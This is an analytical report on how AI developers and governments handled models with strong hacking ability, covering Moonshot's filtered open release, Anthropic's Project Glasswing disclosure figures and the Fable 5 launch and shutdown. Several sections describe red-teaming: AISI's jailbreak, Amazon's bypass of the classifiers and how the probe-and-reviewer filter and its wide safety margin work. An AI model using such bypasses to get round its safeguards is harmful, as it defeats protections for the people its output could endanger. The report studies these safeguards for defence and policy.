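| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 83.0 | 30.4 |
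| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4 | 15.0 |

K3.1 Pro trails all three closed models on both tests. But The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench when the government testers assessed them in July. If the two set-ups are comparable, K3.1 Pro nearly reached that level three months later. The gap in the Vals results is also small, with DeepSeek's model completing 73% of the tasks on average and OpenAI's Daybreak, which only trusted partners may use, completing 81%.

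Moonshot aims not to publish weights that go beyond the most capable hacking models anywhere. It defends releasing K3.1 Pro by claiming, Maier reports, that the model is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule sets no upper limit, so it permits more dangerous open models as closed ones improve. Under the rule, a closed model and an open one with the same score also count as equally risky, although only the closed one stays under its developer's control.

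The risk a release adds is better judged against what attackers can already download. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. The released K3.1 Pro did not beat that score, though the unfiltered version would have. By that measure, removing the cyberattack data kept Moonshot from raising the level of hacking ability that anyone can download, and withholding the weights would have achieved little more. Artificial Analysis's ranking is evidence against this, since it put K3.1 Pro ahead of every other open model.

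Ding and Anderson report that Tencent also reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model, while Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship private. China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on some AI hacking tools the week before Moonshot's launch. The proposal probably came too late to explain the filtering, which Moonshot had to do during training. But a binding rule could make such precautions depend less on each company's judgement.

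Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August. This kind of work uses a model's hacking ability for defence before attackers can download the model. Twelve days is a short time to find flaws, report them and wait for repairs. A gap of two or three months between the hosted launch and the release of the weights would have allowed much more of this work, and customers could still have used K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's service in the meantime.

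## Giving defenders Claude Mythos Preview before the public

About six months before Moonshot launched its filtered model, Anthropic faced a similar problem and chose to keep its model's hacking ability but restrict who could use it. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them, and said it would not release the model to the public. About 50 organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair widely used software before attackers had anything similar.

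Such a restricted release lets the company widen access or end it as it learns more.

### What the tests had shown

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Nobody had trained it specifically to hack. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

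Anthropic's researchers had earlier asked the company's best public model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since repaired. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when they repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack one night and had a working one the next morning.

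The ability to find flaws was less new. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Mythos Preview therefore added risk mostly through its ability to turn flaws into attacks. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this ability concerned Anthropic most.

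The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a 32-step simulated takeover of a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours and which no model had completed before. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

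Anthropic's safety framework did not require the company to withhold the model, as Anthropic stated in the safety report it published at launch. Its managers chose to restrict the model, and managers at another company with the same test results could have chosen differently without breaking any rule.

### Partners and terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model so they could scan their own systems and open-source code.

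Anthropic offered the defenders up to $100 million in usage credits. After using the credits, they would pay $25 for each million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for each million it wrote. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic began letting them share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws responsibly.

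Everyone else, including people with no interest in hacking, went without the model that had the highest coding scores at the time. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, thought the risk was credible and the extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off, though he noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity.

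### Why a head start is a race

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other developers would have models comparable to Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards.

A head start reduces the danger from a flaw only if, before attackers get similar tools, someone finds the flaw and reports it to the software's maintainers, the maintainers write a patch, and users install it. Releasing a patch can increase the danger to users who haven't yet installed it, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. Mythos Preview can turn such known flaws into exploits.

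Carlini and colleagues compare the model to fuzzers, tools that feed random input to a program until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The researchers expect language models to follow the same path, though they admit attackers could gain the advantage in the short term.

Bruce Schneier (2026), a security expert, reached a similar view in an essay with Barath Raghavan. They think defenders will probably win in the end, especially where software is easy to update, as on phones and in web browsers. Cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems are harder to update, and Schneier and Raghavan expect there may be a few years of constant hacks before these systems catch up.

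### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the results for each stage.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected, at any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those 6,202, checked by people | 1,752 |
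| Of those 1,752, real | 1,587 |
| Of those 1,752, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those 530, patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. They found that 90.6% of the flaws checked were real, but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic applied that 62.4% to all 6,202 flaws, which gives about 3,870, to project nearly 3,900 serious flaws. People had confirmed 1,094 of these, and the other 2,800 or so are extrapolated.

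The extrapolation assumes that the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones. If the firms started with the most alarming cases, 3,900 is too high. It could also be too low, since it leaves out serious flaws that the model rated as minor. At launch, Carlini and colleagues reported that experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The later, larger sample gave a weaker result, which is a reason to treat the projection as provisional.

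The 530 reported flaws include 175 that only the model had rated as serious, which Anthropic sent to maintainers who had asked for reports without waiting for a human check. The 530 are therefore not all among the 1,094. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, so the delay started before any volunteer had seen a report.

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, or about 2% of the projected total. Anthropic explained that maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. It added that some had probably published patches without announcing them, and that many were overloaded, so overloaded in some cases that they asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but if that average covers only the flaws already patched, it will rise as the slower ones are finished.

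The partners moved faster, partly because they were repairing their own code. Together they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs services for other companies' websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's update doesn't give the total number of flaws the partners had fixed, so their results are harder to judge than the open-source ones.

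### What happened by November

In May, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 flaws of all severities as reported and 97 as patched (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). These totals are the right baseline because later figures cover every severity. The dashboard for 2 November also includes flaws found by other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026).

| Flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
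|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share of reported flaws doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three flaws a day. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

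Some of the backlog needs no patch, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the results for curl, a widely used data transfer tool. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

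According to the dashboard, 94% of the flaws that outside firms checked were real. That figure doesn't cover the unchecked reports, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Curl may not be typical either. But when Anthropic doesn't sort the real flaws from the false ones, a volunteer has to.

### The argument over the data

In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures whose details it would not release. He also thought something about the data was fishy, though he couldn't say what.

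Anthropic has a good reason for some of the secrecy, since publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers exploit it. To allow checks later, the company publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full description that would change if any word did. When Anthropic reveals a flaw, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the description hasn't changed. But a hash can't show that a flaw is serious, and by November the public ledger had 7,349 hashes for 37,966 suspected flaws.

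Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 entries in the ledger marked as fixed, while the dashboard reported 629 patched flaws (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, VulnCheck, 2026). In September he had counted 202 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity, 2026). The ledger's count is probably incomplete, because Garrity also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, and such entries usually appear once a fix exists. Even so, a company asking for trust should be able to explain why its own two counts differ by a factor of about three.

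Garrity also treats a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. This seems to be a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as one of the company's own findings that turned out to describe the same bug as another.

His most striking figure is that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which he takes as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence, because attackers would also have exploited very few of the flaws if the programme had worked perfectly and defenders had repaired them in time.

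### Rivals caught up within weeks

On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) noted in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a full simulated attack on a company network.

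Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* also cites the company Aisle, which reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. This is weaker evidence than AISI's, because reproducing a known result is easier than searching a whole program for a flaw that may not exist.

The AISI result is the most serious challenge to the decision because it suggests that partners had a clear advantage over the public for only a few weeks, plus the several weeks that many of them had used the model before the announcement. Anthropic can reply that AISI's tests didn't measure everything that mattered. In Anthropic's May update, Mythos Preview still led on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure the ability that had worried the company, exploit writing. Anthropic's June forecast of 6 to 12 months makes sense only if that remaining lead was large.

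Short leads are normal in this field. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then exceeded that trend.

Defenders' most important deadline may be the arrival of a capable open model, which no company can police as OpenAI can police GPT-5.5. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026) reports Schneier's June estimate that open models were less than a year behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a strong candidate for such a model, became available for download seven months after Glasswing began. By then, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported.

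### Organisations without access

Several of Glasswing's launch partners are among the richest companies in the world. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access could help them against smaller competitors. Anthropic's best defence is that billions of people rely on the partners' software, and fixing a browser or operating system protects its users as well as the company that makes it.

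That defence doesn't cover organisations that are slow to install updates. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questions how much the programme will help those with fewer resources. She also asks whether AI companies should decide who is invited into such partnerships, which governments have traditionally helped run.

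All eleven named launch partners are American. Anthropic's April announcement mentions talks with US officials but no foreign government as a partner. Britain's AISI could test the model, but testing doesn't repair the software in British hospitals. An ally that depended on systems outside the programme had no say in how long it had to wait.

Security was a reason to start small, since every additional organisation is another place where an account could be stolen or misused. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Access still depended on the US government. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored access to the successor model, Mythos 5, for a set of US organisations after the government had suspended it.

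Maintainers of small open-source projects could apply for access through a separate scheme, but many already had plenty of reported flaws and too little time to repair them. The original budget did little to help with this, offering $4 million in donations compared with up to $100 million in credits for running the model.

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million for groups that help open-source projects write patches and automate repairs. This funding is better targeted, but it again consists of credits, which volunteers can't use for living expenses. In October the company launched a scanner that maintainers can run on request, though they have to sort the findings themselves.

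### From GPT-2 to tiers of access

Restricted release has an early precedent. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and published only a small version because it feared misuse such as mass-produced fake news. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November.

In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely. He considers OpenAI's caution in 2019 reasonable, even though GPT-2 proved harmless. OpenAI acted on a general worry about the possible effects of easily generated text, while Anthropic had working exploits. OpenAI also released GPT-2 in stages by model size, so everyone got each version at the same time. Anthropic staged access by user, which gave defenders specific work to do during the delay but made the choice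 of users far more important.

By late 2026 vetted access had become a lasting arrangement. OpenAI's Daybreak also uses it. On 6 October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, blocking fewer requests from those it has vetted. It moved Glasswing's members into the tier called Specialized Access.

Anthropic has also tried giving people a model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, it has let business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest patches, which a person must approve. Customers can't ask the model to write an exploit. A suggested patch still reveals where the flaw is, so this method is safe only if customers scan code they own, as Anthropic intends. The method could reach many more small organisations than a programme that vets each user for direct access.

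### How much the head start achieved

The programme led to repairs of several software flaws. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had let attackers crash machines remotely for 27 years. Another, in wolfSSL, a library used on billions of devices, could have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a bank's website is genuine. Defenders would probably have found many of these flaws eventually, some with GPT-5.5 a few weeks later. For those flaws, the benefit is an earlier repair, which matters a great deal if an attacker was about to find the same flaw and very little otherwise.

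Anthropic funded a large search for flaws and kept Mythos Preview from the public, and the two decisions deserve separate credit. The patches came from the search, which the company could have funded while also selling the model to everyone. The restriction prevented attacks that people would have carried out with the model in the meantime, though nobody can count them.

Researchers could make a partial comparison by tracking how often attackers broke into software that partners scanned and similar software that they didn't. The partners are larger and better funded than most organisations, which would bias the result, but comparing each product with its own earlier record would help. Researchers would also need data on how many users had installed the patches, which Anthropic's dashboard doesn't provide because it stops tracking once a maintainer publishes a patch.

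Withholding the model was a sensible precaution given what Anthropic knew in April. The company had working exploits, knew of thousands of unrepaired flaws, and had no safeguards it considered strong enough for a public release. Its decision to spend so much more on finding flaws than on fixing them was weaker. Carlini and colleagues disclosed at launch that fewer than 1% of the flaws found so far had been fully patched, so the company could foresee that repairs would fall behind discoveries.

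## How Claude Fable 5 was released with strict safeguards and then withdrawn by order

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, it had no safeguards it trusted for a public release. By June it believed it had them, and on the 9th it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model with similar hacking ability and filters that passed security questions to a weaker model. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users, and Anthropic shut the model down worldwide until 1 July.

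### One model in two forms

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that check for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry work, attempts to copy the model, and requests for help building rival frontier models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for both models, shows how much hacking ability the filters had to block. Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser, in a test that left out some of the browser's usual defences. Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8, until then the company's best public model, succeeded in 8.8%. Under Anthropic's safety framework, Mythos 5 fell in the lower of two risk tiers for hacking, but managers decided that its scores still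 justified additional safeguards.

The hacking filter works in two stages. A small monitor called a probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything suspicious. A separate language model then reviews the flagged conversations, along with the probe's result, and decides whether to block them. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers a blocked request instead, and the app notifies the user. Outside developers' software usually receives a refusal with a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback.

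In Anthropic's hacking tests, the filter triggered so consistently that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. In one exploit-writing test, it flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so an attacker might get some work done before being blocked.

### The safety margin

A classifier often can't tell what a user intends. Someone who asks for the flaws in a program may own it or want to break into it. Anthropic therefore set the classifier to block many requests the company believed were probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch.

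Suppose, with invented figures, that a service receives a million requests, of which 50 are harmful.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 40 | 48 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 2 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one blocked | 50 | 625 |
| Chance that at least one of ten harmful attempts succeeds | 89% | 34% |

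Widening the margin stops eight more harmful requests and blocks 28,000 more harmless ones, or 3,500 for each additional harmful request stopped. That trade-off looks very poor if each harmful request comes from a different person who gives up when blocked, but better against a persistent attacker. The last row assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. In practice, attackers learn from each failure, but repeated blocks can also draw attention to their accounts. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to study jailbreaks, even though it expected the policy to put off some customers.

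Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 makes a false positive less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer from a capable model. It doesn't help much if the user is paying for Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 can't do the job.

The margin also means that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter may unlock only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic later used this argument to defend the release.

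A more precise filter would have needed a smaller margin. Anthropic wrote in the *System Card* that it had prioritized wide coverage over precision to launch sooner, and would improve precision later. Customers got the model earlier but had more requests blocked unnecessarily.

### What testers had found before the launch

Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, attributed the launch's timing to greater confidence in the safeguards, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Test results supported that confidence. In a public contest, participants tried about 100,000 times to get past similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found two jailbreaks, each for a single fairly simple task, but no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most kinds of hacking help. Anthropic also built an automated attacker, which completed 57% of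 its tasks against Opus 4.8's ordinary safeguards and 5% against Fable 5's.

The contest had limits that would not apply to a real attacker. Participants couldn't automate their attempts through Anthropic's developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block.

Testers at Britain's AISI had more success, and within a few hours developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. AISI warned that it had tested only briefly and that the hours taken were a poor measure of the safeguards' strength.

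AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic had never expected the filter to be perfect. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to watch for the ones that worked. This plan was defensible for a model the company could still withdraw. But AISI was trying to extend its attack to whole tasks, and a few more days might have shown whether it would succeed.

### From the executive order to the return of Fable 5

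President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, a week before the launch. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

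BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order also states that its section on releases does not authorise mandatory licensing.

None of this existed when Fable 5 launched. A source close to Anthropic says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government the launch date several times and heard no objection.

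Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5 that week. They found a way past some of its safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios.

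On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Under American export rules, sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

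Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating over access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners.

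In his final letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Those commitments included working with the government on procedures for future models and reporting malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

### How much the bypass gave an attacker

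Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday, described the flaws the company had seen as minor and already known.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration. What Amazon's researchers had obtained added almost no risk, because anyone could have obtained it elsewhere.

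Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day and that the government's response seemed out of proportion.

This evidence covers the flaws in Amazon's report. It doesn't show what the technique could have done against harder targets, where Mythos 5 succeeds and weaker models fail. Anthropic said the technique exposed none of the abilities that weaker models lack. The best support for that claim would be a test of the technique on tasks that Mythos 5 can complete and Opus 4.8 can't, with published success rates. Anthropic's announcement gives no such figures.

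The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, tried both the original and improved safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

AISI's jailbreak is harder to dismiss than Amazon's because it worked for questions about exploiting flaws as well as finding them, and sometimes for several steps of an attack. Anthropic had described it in the safety report on launch day, 9 June. If the American government thought any bypass found by experts made Fable 5 too dangerous, it had a better reason to object that day than on 12 June.

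### What the government explained

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. He cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that foreign military intelligence services could use, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

An official told reporters that the jailbreak had alarmed the administration, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

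David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, put more emphasis on Anthropic's conduct. He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly when Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* adds that Sacks wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the bypass.

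The two explanations call for different remedies. A patch would satisfy Sacks, but it would not repair a single flaw in a government network.

Accounts also differ on how much chance Anthropic had to respond. Officials said they had spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without any earlier sign that the government saw Fable 5 as a national security threat. Amazon had already sent Anthropic its findings, so the company at least knew which bypass was at issue. A voluntary pause of a few days to train a better filter would have disrupted customers much less than the shutdown did, though this is easier to see now than it was when Anthropic had 90 minutes to decide.

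The administration's distrust predated Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post account of a dispute over who had access to Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

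This dispute may explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's filters could not explain it, because Glasswing's partners already had Mythos 5 without those filters. Withdrawing Mythos 5 from the partners did not stop the public from bypassing Fable 5's filters, and it interrupted the search for flaws, which was the programme's purpose.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers viewed the original safeguards favourably, which is hard to reconcile with Kessler's account unless CAISI changed its assessment or the decision was based on something other than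 the filters.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked for the evidence. They posed 12 questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), including which tests supported the order, whether other public models had the same ability, what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted and who would decide. When the government let Mythos 5 partly return eight days later, it was still unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

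The legal basis was also new. For years the export-control bureau had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Lutnick's letter treated such access as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. The law firm accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

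An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground".

### The repair and its cost

During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

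That figure applies to one technique, and blocking a known attack is easier than blocking a new one. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic promised to reduce these false positives but did not publish their rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often harmless requests are blocked.

The repair probably did little to stop attackers from finding these particular flaws, because Fable 5 now sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could also find them. The repair's value depends on whether the technique could have been extended to tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. If it couldn't, programmers are putting up with extra blocks mainly because the repair helped get the model released again.

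The shutdown was more disruptive. Anthropic said Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and they lost access for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the damage. But businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software had to find every place they used it, switch to another model and check that the replacement met their own rules. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that some systems might switch to the newest model automatically, so a company could be using a controlled model without choosing it.

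The order probably sped up cooperation. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with testing, and tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks. It had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, and several of the promises extended that work. The government might have obtained the same promises without a shutdown, but the shutdown gave Anthropic a strong reason to agree.

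### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a shared framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal in *Redeploying Fable 5* rates a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
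| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker gets from the jailbreak. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability measure how soon it could cause trouble.

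Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low for capability gain, because weaker models could do the same work. AISI's jailbreak would probably score higher for breadth, but it would score low for discoverability as long as AISI kept the method private.

Combining the scores will be difficult. On a scale from 1 to 5, a hypothetical jailbreak that unlocks expert help with many kinds of attack but takes specialists weeks to find and use would score 5, 5, 1 and 1. A hypothetical trick that everybody knows but that unlocks almost nothing would score 1, 1, 5 and 5. The two tie whether a company adds or multiplies the scores. But if somebody publishes an easy script for the first jailbreak, its scores immediately become 5, 5, 5 and 5, while the second still unlocks almost nothing. A sensible rule would give priority to what a jailbreak unlocks and treat secrecy as temporary protection.

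Capability gain is a form of marginal risk, so a jailbreak's score falls as freely available models improve, even though the jailbreak remains just as useful to a criminal.

The scale also needs an independent scorer, because a developer has an obvious interest in giving jailbreaks of its own models low scores, and a rival has an interest in scoring them high. The scale would have helped in June only if CAISI or another independent body had been ready to test Amazon's technique within a day or so. Even then, the government would have needed to decide in advance which score justified a shutdown.

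Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks and to set up a team that watches for reports around the clock. In its example, attackers are already using such a jailbreak to devastate power grids or banks. A useful severity scale would trigger a response well before that point.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Altman called this bad news. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step, and RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

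Observers had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought OpenAI's delay answered the question. But OpenAI was treated much more gently. Officials approached it before the launch, so it had to disappoint people waiting for a model rather than take one away from people using it.

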